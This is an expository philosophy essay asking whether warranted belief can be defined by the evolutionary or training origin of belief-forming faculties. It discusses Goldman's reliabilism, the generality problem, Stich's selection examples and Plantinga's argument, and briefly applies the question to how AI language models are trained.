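# Can warranted belief be defined by the origin of the faculties that produce it?

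## Judging a belief by how it was produced

Many theories in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, judge a belief by the evidence or reasons a person has at the time. Others judge it by the process that produced it. Most of these describe the process by what it does, but a more radical theory describes it only by where it came from. On this view, human beliefs are warranted because natural selection built the faculties that form them. The same idea might now apply to AI systems, whose faculties come from training.

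Ruth looks at the railway's app, which shows a ten-minute delay for her train, and concludes that the train is late. Her *belief* is her taking the train to be late. The belief is *true* if the train is late, however she came to think so. It has *justification* if she holds it properly, which she can do even if the belief is false. If the railway posted the delay by mistake, Ruth still did nothing wrong in trusting it.

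Now suppose that the app froze overnight and still shows yesterday's delay, and that today's train happens to be ten minutes late too. Ruth's belief is true and she is justified in holding it, but most people would hesitate to say that she *knows* the train is late, because she is right only by luck. Her belief lacks *warrant*, which is whatever property a true belief needs in order to be knowledge.

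*Rationality* is a looser word. It usually applies to a person or a way of thinking, and it concerns how well someone handles the information she has. If a colleague had told Ruth about the frozen app and she had kept trusting it, she would have been irrational and her belief would have lost its justification. The two notions overlap so much that some authors use the words interchangeably.

Ruth's brother Tom, who is still in the shower, also believes the train will be late, because he wants it to be. His belief is as true as hers, but it is flawed because it came from wishful thinking.

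### Reliable processes and their history

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, built a theory on contrasts of this kind. He wanted to state the conditions for justified belief without using the word "justified" or related terms such as "has good grounds" or "knows", since a definition in those terms would leave justification unexplained. Several older proposals met this requirement but failed. One was that a belief is justified if the believer is psychologically unable to doubt it. But Goldman pointed out that during Watergate, someone might have been so dazzled by the presidency that no evidence could make him doubt Nixon, and his trust would still not have been justified. Another proposal was that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. Every belief in a mathematical truth passes this test, even one reached through confused reasoning,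 because the truth holds whether or not anyone believes it.

None of these proposals restricts what *caused* the belief, so Goldman asked which causes confer justification. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection do, and the beliefs they produce are mostly true, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization do not, and they produce error a large part of the time. He proposed that the difference is *reliability*, the share of true beliefs among those a process produces in stated circumstances. Reliability comes in degrees, which fits how people talk about justification. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing that he saw one than someone who caught a glimpse from far away. Goldman deliberately left vague how reliable a process must be, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification is vague in the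 same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds only that the threshold must be above one half, presumably well above.

In this theory, a *belief-forming process* is an operation that takes inputs such as experiences or earlier beliefs and produces beliefs. It is a general type, since only a type can have a success rate. But one belief falls under many types, each with its own rate. Goldman raised this generality problem himself and did not claim to solve it. With some hesitation, he counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, because he thought justification depends on how well a person deals with the input that reaches him.

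The theory has two clauses. The first covers processes that don't start from beliefs, such as seeing. If such a process is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified. Ruth's belief that the screen shows a ten-minute delay is justified in this way.

She infers her next belief, that the train is late, from what the screen shows and her belief that the app is usually right. Plain reliability is too strict a standard for inference, because even impeccable reasoning will often lead to a false conclusion if the premises are false. The relevant standard is *conditional reliability*, the share of true outputs when the inputs are true. The second clause therefore says that a belief is justified if both the process that produced it was conditionally reliable and the beliefs that went into that process were themselves justified. Whether those beliefs were justified depends on how they were produced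 in turn, and so on back to processes that took in no beliefs. Goldman summarizes a justified belief as one with an ancestry of reliable or conditionally reliable operations.

This makes justification depend on the past. A woman may believe that Lincoln was born in 1809 but have long forgotten where she learned it. If she got the date from a good source and her memory kept it intact, her belief is still justified, though she could not now defend it. If she started from a wild guess, her belief is unjustified, even if it comes with the same feeling of remembering. Goldman contrasted his view with "current time-slice" theories, on which justification depends only on what is true of the believer at the moment of belief. He considered a compromise that would look only at the last step of the reasoning, and he granted that someone who reasons soundly from bad premises has, in a sense, done as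 well as could be expected. But he thought justification in this sense was too remote from knowledge, which requires the whole history to be sound.

One weakness of the theory is that reliability falls over a chain of steps. If each of ten steps preserves truth 95 per cent of the time, and errors never cancel out, the last belief will be true only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), yet it counts as justified under the two clauses. Goldman conceded this in a note, but replied that he was describing the everyday notion, which people formed without thinking about such chains. Another problem case is a man whose parents tell him, falsely but with apparent sincerity, that his memories of being seven are the after-effects of amnesia. The memories are genuine and the process behind them is reliable, but he should not go on trusting them. To handle this case, Goldman added a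 condition: the believer must have no other reliable process available that, if he had also used it, would have led him to drop the belief. Taking his parents' testimony into account is such a process.

The phrase "in stated circumstances" raises a harder problem, because a success rate is meaningless until someone specifies where to measure it. Goldman was unsure whether wishful thinking would be justified in a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, even though it would be reliable there. He offered several possible solutions, including counting only success in surroundings that nobody has manipulated and judging every imaginary case by what is reliable in the actual world. Later critics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, reversed the case by imagining people with experiences just like ours whom a demon deceives about everything. These people's perception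 is unreliable, but their beliefs seem no less justified than ours.

### Evolution as the source of the faculties

None of this explains why people have mostly reliable faculties. The obvious candidate is natural selection, which Quine (1969) discusses in *Natural Kinds* in connection with induction, the practice of expecting new cases to resemble old ones. Induction needs a sense of which things resemble which, and it is fair to wonder why an inborn sense of similarity should match the real groupings in nature. Quine found "some encouragement in Darwin", since creatures that persistently get their inductions wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before they reproduce. He was half-joking, and he was not offering a definition. In the same essay he treats the inborn sense of similarity as a starting point, which people revise as they grow up and which science eventually replaces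 with its own standards.

Work in this spirit is called *evolutionary epistemology*, a term the psychologist Donald Campbell coined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* distinguishes two programmes. One studies how brains, senses and other equipment for thinking evolved. The other treats the growth of ideas and scientific theories as a kind of selection among conjectures rather than organisms. The success of either programme does not support the other, and only the first bears on whether the origin of a *faculty* can make its beliefs warranted.

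The simplest model in the encyclopedia's entry has an animal in an environment with two possible states. In a made-up example, food lies north of a lake on four days in five and south on the fifth, and the animal gains one unit by going to the right side and nothing otherwise. An animal that follows a detector that is right three times in four, whichever side the food is on, gains 0.75 units a day on average. One that always goes north gains 0.8, so selection would favour the animal that ignores the detector, even if the detector took no energy to run. Calculations of this kind can show which disposition spreads, but not whether the animal has any rational belief about where the food is.

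Critics such as Jaegwon Kim have raised this objection to the whole field. They argue that epistemology asks how people *ought* to form beliefs, and a causal account of how people came to form them does not answer that question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evolutionary epistemologists hold that their accounts compete with the traditional ones, while others hold that the traditional questions are best abandoned. Campbell seems to have meant the evolutionary account to complement traditional epistemology, leaving the prescriptive questions to others.

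In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, Feldman (1988) sets out and disputes an argument from evolution to rationality. According to the argument, true beliefs help survival more than false ones do, so reliable ways of forming beliefs help survival more than unreliable ways. It adds that reliable ways are rational, and concludes that people, having evolved, must form beliefs in rational ways. The argument ties rationality to reliability and uses evolution only as a reason to expect people to be reliable. Someone who accepts every step could therefore still agree with Goldman about what makes a belief justified.

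Philosophers dispute how good a reason a faculty's evolved origin gives us to trust it. Vlerick and Broadbent (2015), in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, accept that an evolved origin does not discredit human faculties, but deny that it justifies every belief those faculties produce. People are good at judging where a thrown stone will land, but the same intuitive physics includes the idea that objects are naturally at rest and that a moving one carries a kind of impetus, which Newton's physics contradicts. Vlerick and Broadbent propose testing each faculty in each domain, using tests it could fail. For example, we can test a thermometer against other thermometers, but testing it against its own past readings is worthless. They note that this resembles Goldman's approach, and it does, since they are ultimately looking for a record of getting things right.

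### Three ways to say which process

All these views fit, or nearly fit, one schema:

*A belief is warranted if and only if process P produced it.*

The schema has no content until someone specifies P, which can be done in three quite different ways. The first is to describe how P *operates*. For example, P might take in light from a surface and produce beliefs about its shape, or take in premises and produce conclusions that follow from them. The second is to use P's *record of truth*, so that P is any process that produces mostly true beliefs in specified circumstances. The third is to use P's *origin*, so that P is, for example, whatever natural selection built. An *origin-only definition* specifies P by its origin alone.

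Goldman's theory uses a process's operation and record, but not its origin. The way a process operates determines which process it is, and its record determines whether the beliefs it produces are justified. (This is a theory of justification, and Goldman allowed that a justified true belief may still fall short of knowledge, so "justified" has to stand in for "warranted" in the schema.) He called the theory "Historical or Genetic", but the relevant history is that of the belief, through one person's perceptions, memories and inferences. How the person came to have those faculties falls outside the boundary he drew at the nervous system. Two people whose eyes and brains work alike, with the same success, would have equally justified beliefs even if evolution had produced one of them and a laboratory the other.

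In a well-known objection to reliabilism, Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day the power makes him believe that the President is in New York. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reliabilism implies that Norman is justified in this belief, which BonJour found absurd because Norman has no reason to trust the power. The example does not specify where the clairvoyance came from, since neither the reliabilist verdict nor BonJour's objection depends on it. To apply a definition based only on origin, we would first need to know how Norman got the power.

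Few philosophers have defined warranted belief by the origin of the faculties alone. Quine did not, and the argument that Feldman disputes needs reliability to connect origin to warrant. The definition is still worth taking seriously, partly because people easily slip into it when speaking loosely ("we evolved to think this way, so it must be rational") and partly because natural selection is no longer the only process that produces systems that seem to form beliefs.

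AI language models also have an origin, which people designed. In *pretraining*, developers run a model through an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. *Post-training* then changes how the model behaves. Developers train it on examples of good answers and adjust it towards answers that people or other models rate highly. More recently, they have also given models a lot of practice on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests, and rewarded correct answers. It is open to dispute whether a model has beliefs in the full sense, but it at least has states that lead it to treat some claims as true when it answers and reasons. Those states have a causal history, just as Ruth's belief about the train does.

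Natural selection and a training procedure are two origins that could take the place of P. Can either define warranted belief without a further condition on how the faculty works or how often it is right?

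## Why naming only the origin fails to separate good beliefs from bad

Suppose that natural selection alone takes the place of P, so that a belief is warranted if and only if it comes from faculties that selection built. Ruth's belief that her train is late passes, since she relied on her eyes and her capacity for inference, and both evolved. Tom's belief passes too, because the brain that did his wishful thinking evolved in the same way. The argument generalizes:

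1. A belief is warranted if and only if it comes from faculties with origin O.
2. All of a creature's beliefs come from faculties with origin O.
3. Therefore, all of the creature's beliefs are warranted.

A defender could deny that all of a creature's beliefs share an origin. Philosophers sometimes imagine a belief caused by a tumour or a blow to the head, neither of which selection built. But excluding such beliefs would still leave in those formed by wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization. The defender could also count only inborn faculties, not learned skills. That would exclude reading a timetable, which is a good way to find out when a train leaves, and would still include wishful thinking if people are born with a tendency to it. Or the defender could say that wishful thinking is a malfunction or a by-product, which selection did not favour. That may be right, but it relies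 on a claim about what the faculties are *for*, which the bare definition does not make.

People who call this kind of definition "empty" may be making any of three complaints, and one can apply without the others.

The argument above objects that the definition excludes nothing. Strictly, that is true only if every thinker has the origin the definition names. If some thinkers evolved and others were made in a laboratory, the definition would exclude every belief of the laboratory group. But it would still not separate good beliefs from bad within a single mind, which we need to do to tell Ruth's belief from Tom's.

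A different complaint is that the definition is true only by stipulation. Anyone can use "warranted" to mean "produced by evolved faculties", but someone who wonders whether to trust her memory learns nothing from that choice. A stipulated definition can exclude most beliefs and still be arbitrary, as "a belief is warranted if and only if someone formed it on a Tuesday" does. Goldman's theory is also a definition, but he tested it against beliefs that people already regard as justified or unjustified. The origin-only definition does badly on that test because it gives Tom's belief the same status as Ruth's.

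The third complaint is that the definition doesn't determine whether a belief is warranted, because it leaves open what counts as the process that produced it. For example, a gambler sees a fair coin land tails five times and believes that heads is now due. His brain comes from natural selection, but his habit of betting against a run may come from evenings in a casino. His belief has the approved origin if "the process" is his brain, but perhaps not if it is the habit.

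### A thousand judgments

A natural repair is to keep identifying the belief-forming process by its origin, but also to require that the process be reliable. In the following made-up example, one person makes 1,000 judgments, all with evolved faculties.

| Source of the judgment | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vision by daylight | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| Vision at dusk | 100 | 60 | 60% |
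| Hearsay | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Guesses from the gambler's fallacy | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All "native faculties" together | 1,000 | 858 | 85.8% |

The *gambler's fallacy* is the mistake of thinking that past tosses of a fair coin change the chances of the next one. Because the chances stay even, guesses based on this fallacy are right half of the time.

If the process is "native faculties", its rate is 85.8 per cent. With a threshold for warrant of 80 per cent, all 1,000 judgments pass, including the gambler's guesses. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent excludes the guesses, but also the 600 judgments by daylight, which are almost always right. No other threshold would help, because all the person's beliefs share one score and pass or fail together. The repair answers the complaint about stipulation, because it connects the definition to truth. It could also exclude all the beliefs of a creature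 with bad enough faculties, but it can't separate that creature's better beliefs from its worse ones.

Replacing "native faculties" with smaller groups brings out a further difficulty. Whether a judgment passes depends on how we group it, even though the person, the judgments and the facts stay the same. Vision as a whole is right 648 times in 700, or about 93 per cent, so a visual judgment made at dusk passes if we classify it as vision, but fails if we classify it as vision at dusk. Hearsay on its own just reaches the threshold, but if we group it with the gambler's guesses as "judgments about things the person has not observed", the group is right 210 times in 300, or 70 per cent, and hearsay fails.

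### The generality problem

Goldman raised the generality problem about his own theory, and Conee and Feldman (1998) developed it into a sustained attack in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The process that led to her belief belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. People generally do the last of these badly, though here the obstruction is a pane of glass. Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory does not imply anything about whether Smith's belief is justified.

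Feldman had earlier named the two ways of choosing a type badly, in a passage that Alston (1995) quotes in *How to Think about Reliability*. A type that is too broad leads to the *No-Distinction Problem*. If the type is simply "inferring", the conclusions of good and bad inferences are equally justified. "Native faculties" is about as broad as a type can be. A type that is too narrow leads to the *Single Case Problem*. If each of the 1,000 judgments had its own type, 858 types would have a perfect record and 142 would have a record of zero. All true beliefs, including the gambler's lucky ones, would then be justified, and all false beliefs would be unjustified.

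Alston thinks the Single Case Problem rests on a misunderstanding of reliability. A new thermometer may be perfectly reliable before anyone has used it. Likewise, the reliability of a belief-forming process is the share of its beliefs that *would* be true over many varied situations of the sort people typically encounter, whatever its record so far. This seems right, so a type with one actual instance need not be 100 or zero percent reliable. But it leaves open how broadly to define the type.

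Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must be *principled*, which rules out choosing a type for each case to fit a verdict already reached. They compare this to a theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, where the theorist identifies the suitable type by checking which horse won. The solution must also give *defensible verdicts*, so the reliability of the chosen types must rise and fall with how justified the beliefs are. And it must keep to the *spirit of reliabilism*. A theory with only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might give plausible results, but the evidence would explain them and the references to processes would be unnecessary.

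The type "native faculties" meets the demand for principle surprisingly well, since one rule covers every belief and isn't adjusted case by case. But it can't produce defensible verdicts. A general rule based on origin may sort beliefs in a way that has nothing to do with how good they are.

Ordinary categories do better, though not well enough. Goldman relied on categories such as careful perception and hasty scanning, but Conee and Feldman point out that a hasty glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the yard and useless for seeing how many leaves it has. They also consider Mark Heller's suggestion that the context in which someone calls a process reliable determines which type of process is meant. Sometimes it does, as when a man who has just listed three ways of starting his old car says "that process is reliable" and leaves no doubt which he means. But most talk about knowledge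 doesn't follow such a list, and the speaker may have the wrong process in mind. Jones might think that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in poor light, when in fact she recognized its song. Whether she knows what bird it was depends on how she identified it, not on how Jones thinks she did.

### Sorting processes by how they work

Alston's own solution relies on psychology. He argues that whenever someone forms a belief, a particular habit or mechanism turns certain features of the input into a belief with a certain content. The mechanism carries out a *function* in the mathematical sense, a rule that assigns outputs to inputs, and this function determines the mechanism's type. Smith might recognize the maple by its leaves, its bark or its overall shape, and there is a fact about which of these she used. The same goes for inference. Someone who believes that John will come to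 the party if he is well, and that John is well, may conclude that John will come because he follows a valid rule. Or he may draw that conclusion from any two beliefs about John, in which case his reasoning is bad even though this instance looks valid. We could find out which by giving him other premises and seeing what he concludes.

This approach identifies processes by their operation. It also depends on what Alston calls *psychological realism*, the assumption that exactly one function is (almost) always at work. He admits that if there is no fact about which function is at work, reliabilists may as well "pack their bags and go home".

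Conee and Feldman deny that a belief-forming process belongs to only one real type. When a pot of water boils at sea level, the event is a case of boiling water at that pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid, and all three describe what physically happened. When Smith identifies a maple by its leaf, she exercises both a disposition to call such leaves maple and a wider disposition to sort trees by their leaves, and both are real features of her psychology. Alston sometimes avoids this problem by making the functions from inputs to beliefs so specific that any difference in input that the person registers makes a different function. But then the types become too narrow. Suppose Smith recognizes an elm because she knows what elm leaves look like. Jones counts the notches on the same leaf, divides by six, which is his "tree number", and gets nine, which he believes is the magic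 number for elms. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like this one, then a type limited to forming the belief that the tree is an elm in response to that exact look is highly reliable for both of them. The theory would have to say that Jones's numerology justifies his belief as well as Smith's knowledge justifies hers.

Juan Comesaña proposed using the evidence instead. Wallbridge's *Solving the Current Generality Problem* (2016) quotes his formula for the relevant type, "producing a belief that p based on evidence E", where p is what the person believes. Here p is that heads comes next and E is the run of five tails. Beliefs of this type are true half of the time, so the proposal rules out the gambler's guess without reference to anyone's ancestry. It too describes what the believer does, which is to base a belief on evidence. Wallbridge agrees that the type should depend on the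 basis of the belief, but objects that Comesaña's types are too specific. For example, if someone believes a theorem because of a horoscope, the type "believing this theorem because of that horoscope" can never produce a false belief, since the theorem is true in all circumstances. Conee and Feldman had made the same objection to Alston's narrowest types.

The most detailed reply is by Lyons (2019), in *Algorithm and Parameters*. He uses *algorithm* to mean a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. People can multiply two numbers and get the same product by different algorithms, such as looking up the answer in a table, adding repeatedly or using the method taught in schools. He argues that psychologists already sort processes this way. They debate whether people recognize faces by a different process from other objects, but nobody supposes that recognizing ukuleles takes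 a different process from recognizing candles. He proposes a test for how finely to divide processes. If no brain damage could remove the ability to recognize dogs without also removing the ability to recognize cats, the two abilities do not involve distinct algorithms.

Algorithms alone are too coarse, since a person may use the same one at noon and at dusk. Lyons therefore adds *parameters*, psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way over a wide range of inputs. Examples are the contrast of the retinal image, level of attention, and mood. The day of the week is not a parameter, because no psychological law involves it. The relevant type is the complete algorithm plus the values of all its parameters. In the example of the 1,000 judgments, this separates vision by daylight from vision at dusk, whether or not they use the same algorithm, and separates both from the gambler's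 guesses.

It also deals with lucky successes. If someone "multiplies" by adding, she will get two times two right and nearly everything else wrong. Lyons says her belief that two times two is four is as unjustified as the rest, because the same bad algorithm produced it. Jones's numerology would fail for the same reason if he applies it to trees in general.

Some of this solution's verdicts will seem odd. A bird-watcher may use one algorithm for all birds and, without knowing it, be much more accurate with some species than with others. If no parameter differs, Lyons has to say that all her identifications are equally justified, and he reports that some fellow reliabilists reject this. In practice, nobody can yet write down the full algorithm and parameters behind even a simple belief. Lyons replies that we can often compare two processes without describing either completely, as when one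 person solves a logic problem sober and with care and another solves it drunk while chasing toddlers. That is fair, but the solution still depends partly on what psychology will find. It is still the best of the three, because its lower limit on types comes from scientists who had independent reasons for drawing it.

All three authors sort processes by what happens when a belief forms. Lyons explicitly sets aside how far back a process extends, including whether a learned process must have been learned in a reliable way. A faculty's history could matter there, but we would still have to ask whether that history was reliable.

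Bishop (2010), in *Why the Generality Problem Is Everybody's Problem*, argues that anyone who defends a belief by pointing out that it came from a reliable process has to say why the reliability of that type of process matters, whatever theory of justification they hold. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disagrees and describes the problem as one for process reliabilism and a few near relatives. If Bishop is right, the generality problem leaves reliabilism no worse off than its rivals, but this wouldn't help the definition by origin, because the one type it names is far too broad.

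### Cohen and the authority of human competence

L. Jonathan Cohen perhaps came nearer than any other philosopher to saying that all human reasoning is correct because humans do it. Rysiew (2008) summarizes Cohen's 1981 argument in *Rationality Disputes*, a survey of the quarrel over human irrationality. Psychologists had been collecting evidence that people reason badly. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate with a history of political activism, and asked people to rank several statements about her by probability. Of the students without training in statistics, 89 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among graduate students of decision science, 85 per cent made the same mistake.

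Cohen asked where the standard for calling this an error comes from. His answer was *reflective equilibrium*, a process in which people adjust their general principles of reasoning and their intuitions about particular inferences to fit each other until the two agree. He thought there was no further standard, since a theory of how people ought to reason "must be based ultimately on the data of human intuition". On this view, experiments can't show that normal people lack the competence to reason well, because that competence is the source of the norms. Their mistakes are *performance errors*, like those of someone who can add but gets a sum wrong when tired.

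Like the origin-only definition, this makes correct reasoning whatever a certain source endorses. But Cohen's source is the considered judgment of human reasoners, and his argument doesn't depend on how they came to have that judgment. He still counts a lapse as an error, because it departs from principles that the same person would accept on reflection. If a student in the experiment sees the mistake about Linda when someone explains it, Cohen can say that her first ranking was wrong by her own standards. His view therefore avoids the complaint that it excludes nothing, at least where people would take back their mistakes.

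The gambler's fallacy is a harder case for Cohen. Rysiew cites Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett, among others, for the objection that most ordinary people may well be in reflective equilibrium about it. They find it natural to think that heads is due after a run of tails, and this judgment agrees with a general principle they accept, that chance evens itself out in this way. If so, Cohen's account implies that the principle is correct and that a gambler who applies it makes no performance error, because it is part of his competence. Yet in the example above, the gambler's guesses were true half of the time, exactly as often as if he had ignored the previous tosses. Cohen's distinction between competence and performance therefore identifies only the mistakes that people would reject on reflection.

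Critics of Cohen's argument have suggested that the equilibrium that counts should be the one reached by experts, who take into account statistics and the scientific study of how people think. Rysiew notes that some people do learn to recognize and correct their fallacies, so training can help. This revision gives the right answer about the coin, but it changes the view. Gamblers are as human as experts, so being human can't explain why the experts' intuitions have authority. The obvious reason to prefer them is that a person who has learned statistics makes better predictions about coins.

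## Why natural selection can favour faculties that mislead

If a definition of warrant requires only an origin in natural selection, every belief that an evolved brain forms counts as warranted. A defender can narrow the definition to faculties that selection *favoured*, meaning those that spread because they helped their owners survive and reproduce. Many inherited traits are instead by-products of useful traits or became common by chance. If Tom's wishful thinking is a by-product, the narrower definition correctly classes his belief about the train as unwarranted.

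The narrower definition therefore excludes some beliefs, but they may be the wrong ones. It is false if selection can favour a faculty that produces unwarranted beliefs, or if people can get warranted beliefs from abilities that selection never favoured.

In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) considered and rejected almost the same definition, applied to rational reasoning instead of warrant. He argued that if "rational" just means "favoured by selection", it is trivial that selection favours rational reasoning. He also thought the definition missed the point of the psychological research, because psychologists who report that people reason irrationally mean that people break the rules of logic and probability theory, not that their reasoning did not evolve.

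A defender could reply that the psychologists are judging reasoning by the wrong standards. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, ask which standards are appropriate for an animal whose mind was designed by natural selection, and they note that psychologists originally took theirs from fields such as logic and statistics. But a defender would still need a reason to think that a way of reasoning is good because selection favoured it, and the usual reason is that true beliefs are useful.

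### From survival to rationality

The argument that Feldman disputes has two premises, that natural selection favours ways of reasoning that mostly yield true beliefs and that such ways of reasoning are rational. Stich had already pieced together a version of it from hints in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Dennett had suggested that we could treat creatures on another planet as rational believers if natural selection had operated there. The same would apply to people, so psychologists who find widespread irrationality would have to be misreading their experiments. Stich rejects both premises of this argument.

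Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, defend a longer version of the argument that states the assumptions the short one leaves out. These are that beliefs guide what an animal does, that they have a basis in the brain, and that selection is the main force in evolution. They cite Stich's *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) as one of the works that attack the last assumption. Feldman similarly objects that even if rational reasoning would be an advantage, it doesn't follow that people reason that way. Papineau, in *The Evolution of Knowledge*, gives one reason why they might not, which is that selection has to build on structures already in place.

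These objections weaken the argument, but they don't affect the narrowed definition, which concerns only faculties that selection favoured. The definition has a problem if some of those faculties are unreliable.

Stich uses experiments on rats to argue that natural selection can favour faculties that mislead. John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, followed by enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage they had eaten in, or pellets of an unusual size. If they had eaten two foods before falling ill, which one they avoided depended much more on how novel each food was than on how recently they had eaten it.

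The rats behave as though they believe that anything with that flavour will make them ill. This is false in the laboratory, where radiation caused the illness. Stich suspects that most such beliefs are false in the wild too, because rats probably catch most of their illnesses from viruses and bacteria that don't travel in distinctively flavoured food. He knew of no figures on this but thought his argument didn't need them. If his guess were right, no biologist would find it puzzling, because a rat loses only a meal by avoiding a harmless food but dies if it keeps eating poison.

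Feldman thinks some of Stich's criticisms rely on unsubstantiated readings of psychological experiments. But he agrees that selection need not favour only, or even primarily, reliable ways of forming beliefs.

### Misses and false alarms

Simple arithmetic shows the same thing without assumptions about rats. Suppose an animal meets 100 other animals, 5 of them predators. Failing to notice a predator does it 100 units of harm on average, and running away from a harmless animal does 1. Detector A recognises 90 per cent of predators and 90 per cent of harmless animals. Detector B recognises 99 per cent of predators but only 70 per cent of harmless animals. The table gives the average results for both, and for two detectors that each give the same answer every time.

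| Detector | Predators missed | False alarms | Right judgments | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.5 | 9.5 | 90 | 59.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 28.5 | about 71 | 33.5 |
| Always "harmless" | 5 | 0 | 95 | 500 |
| Always "predator" | 0 | 95 | 5 | 95 |

Selection would favour B over A, although A is right far more often. The most accurate of the four detectors never detects a predator, and it also leads to by far the greatest losses. Only 5 of B's roughly 33 alarms are correct, so if each alarm is a belief that a predator is near, about 85 per cent of those beliefs are false.

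B does better than A only if a miss does more than about 42 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss did 20 units of harm, the total harm would be 19.5 units for A and 29.5 for B, and selection would favour A, the more accurate detector.

One reply is that B's alarms may be cautious actions that follow from accurate beliefs, and so may involve no false beliefs. Someone who buys fire insurance doesn't believe that her house will burn down. Likewise, an animal might correctly believe that there is a small chance of a predator in the bushes, and run anyway. Given the losses in the example, running is the better choice whenever that chance is above about 1 per cent.

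Stich anticipates a similar protest that the rats acquire an aversion rather than a belief. He answers that selection could just as well produce ways of reasoning that are usually wrong but "right when it counts most". That is true, but it only shows that such reasoning is possible. To find out whether a particular animal has a false belief or a cautious policy, we would have to look at what else it does. If it avoids the same bushes the next day and hunts elsewhere, that suggests it believed a predator was there, though extreme caution might also explain this.

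A possible case is still enough to refute the definition. If "warranted" *means* "produced by a faculty that selection favoured", there could not be a species in which selection favoured B and B's alarms were unwarranted beliefs. But there could easily be such a species. Showing that human faculties are like this takes more than a possible case. Boudry and Vlerick say that directly useful false beliefs are hard to find, and they quote Dennett and Ryan McKay's view that, although selection rewards only survival, "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

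The fact that B's beliefs serve the animal well does not show that they are warranted. Papineau calls a method *epistemically rational* to the extent that it produces true beliefs, and *widely rational* to the extent that it strikes the best balance between truth and other aims, such as saving time and finding out things that matter. B may be the better method in the wide sense, but Papineau points out that the everyday notions of knowledge and justified belief ignore these other aims. A man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden has wasted his time, but he does know how many there are. His belief is knowledge even though it is useless, so usefulness is not what a belief needs in order to be warranted.

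### Reliable in the wrong place

Stich also rejects the premise that reliable reasoning is rational. One of his examples is a species of toad that learns from one bad experience not to eat a noxious millipede. But these toads will keep swallowing airgun pellets rolled past them until they are full of metal. With a little anthropomorphism, we can say that the toad infers each time that the pellet is good to eat. Such inferences usually give it true beliefs, but Stich is inclined to think they are inappropriate for pellets.

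Stich has some sympathy with the objection that nobody knows what counts as rational for a toad, so he adds a human case. People tend to expect causes to resemble their effects, and so to assume that great events have great causes. Nisbett and Lee Ross, psychologists he cites, use this habit to explain why the Azande, a people of central Africa, treated ringworm with fowl droppings, which look like the infection. They think it also affects how people today explain disease and crime. The habit may have served hunter-gatherers well, but it is a poor guide to the causes of cancer.

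A reliabilist can accept these examples by measuring reliability in the believer's current circumstances. The toad's method is unreliable when there are pellets around, so its beliefs about them are unjustified. The narrowed definition doesn't allow this, because a faculty's evolutionary history stays the same when its surroundings change. The toad's beliefs about pellets and beetles come from the same favoured faculty, so the definition has to count both as warranted.

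Some evolutionary psychologists defend human reasoning by judging it in the environment where it evolved. Papineau thinks their disagreement with psychologists who emphasize human error is smaller than they suppose. Both sides accept that people rely on "quick and dirty" methods, which worked well enough in ancestral conditions and often fail in modern ones. The defence needs to appeal to ancestral conditions only because the methods work less well today.

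### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has much more radical doubts. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, defines *naturalism* as the view that there is no such person as God or anything like God. He argues that someone who accepts both naturalism and evolution has a reason to distrust all of his own faculties. He isn't attacking evolution, which he thinks God could have guided. (He also has a positive theory of warrant, based on what faculties are supposed to do.)

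Selection acts on beliefs only through behaviour, so everything depends on how the two are related. Plantinga considers a population of creatures like us and distinguishes four possibilities:

- Their beliefs have no effect on their behaviour.
- Their beliefs affect behaviour, but only through the physical properties of the brain states involved. The *content* of a belief, which is what the creature takes to be the case, makes no difference.
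- The content does make a difference, but a harmful one.
- The content makes a difference and is useful.

In the first two cases, selection could not favour true beliefs over false ones, because their truth would have no effect on survival. Plantinga sets the third aside as very unlikely. The last is the common-sense view, but he argues that even this gives less support to reliability than people suppose, because an action results from a belief together with a desire. Paul, a prehistoric hominid, might run away from a tiger because he thinks it is dangerous and wants to live. But he might instead like the idea of being eaten, and run off to look for a better tiger because he thinks this one is unlikely to eat him.

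One lucky pairing doesn't show that *most* of Paul's beliefs could be false. Plantinga therefore imagines that Paul thinks all plants and animals are witches, and that each of his beliefs about them has the form "that witch is such-and-such". All these beliefs would be false, yet Paul could survive with them. The example is weaker than it seems, because the beliefs can still be partly accurate. If Paul believes that a hungry witch is approaching from the left, he is wrong about witches but right about the direction and the hunger, which is what keeps him alive.

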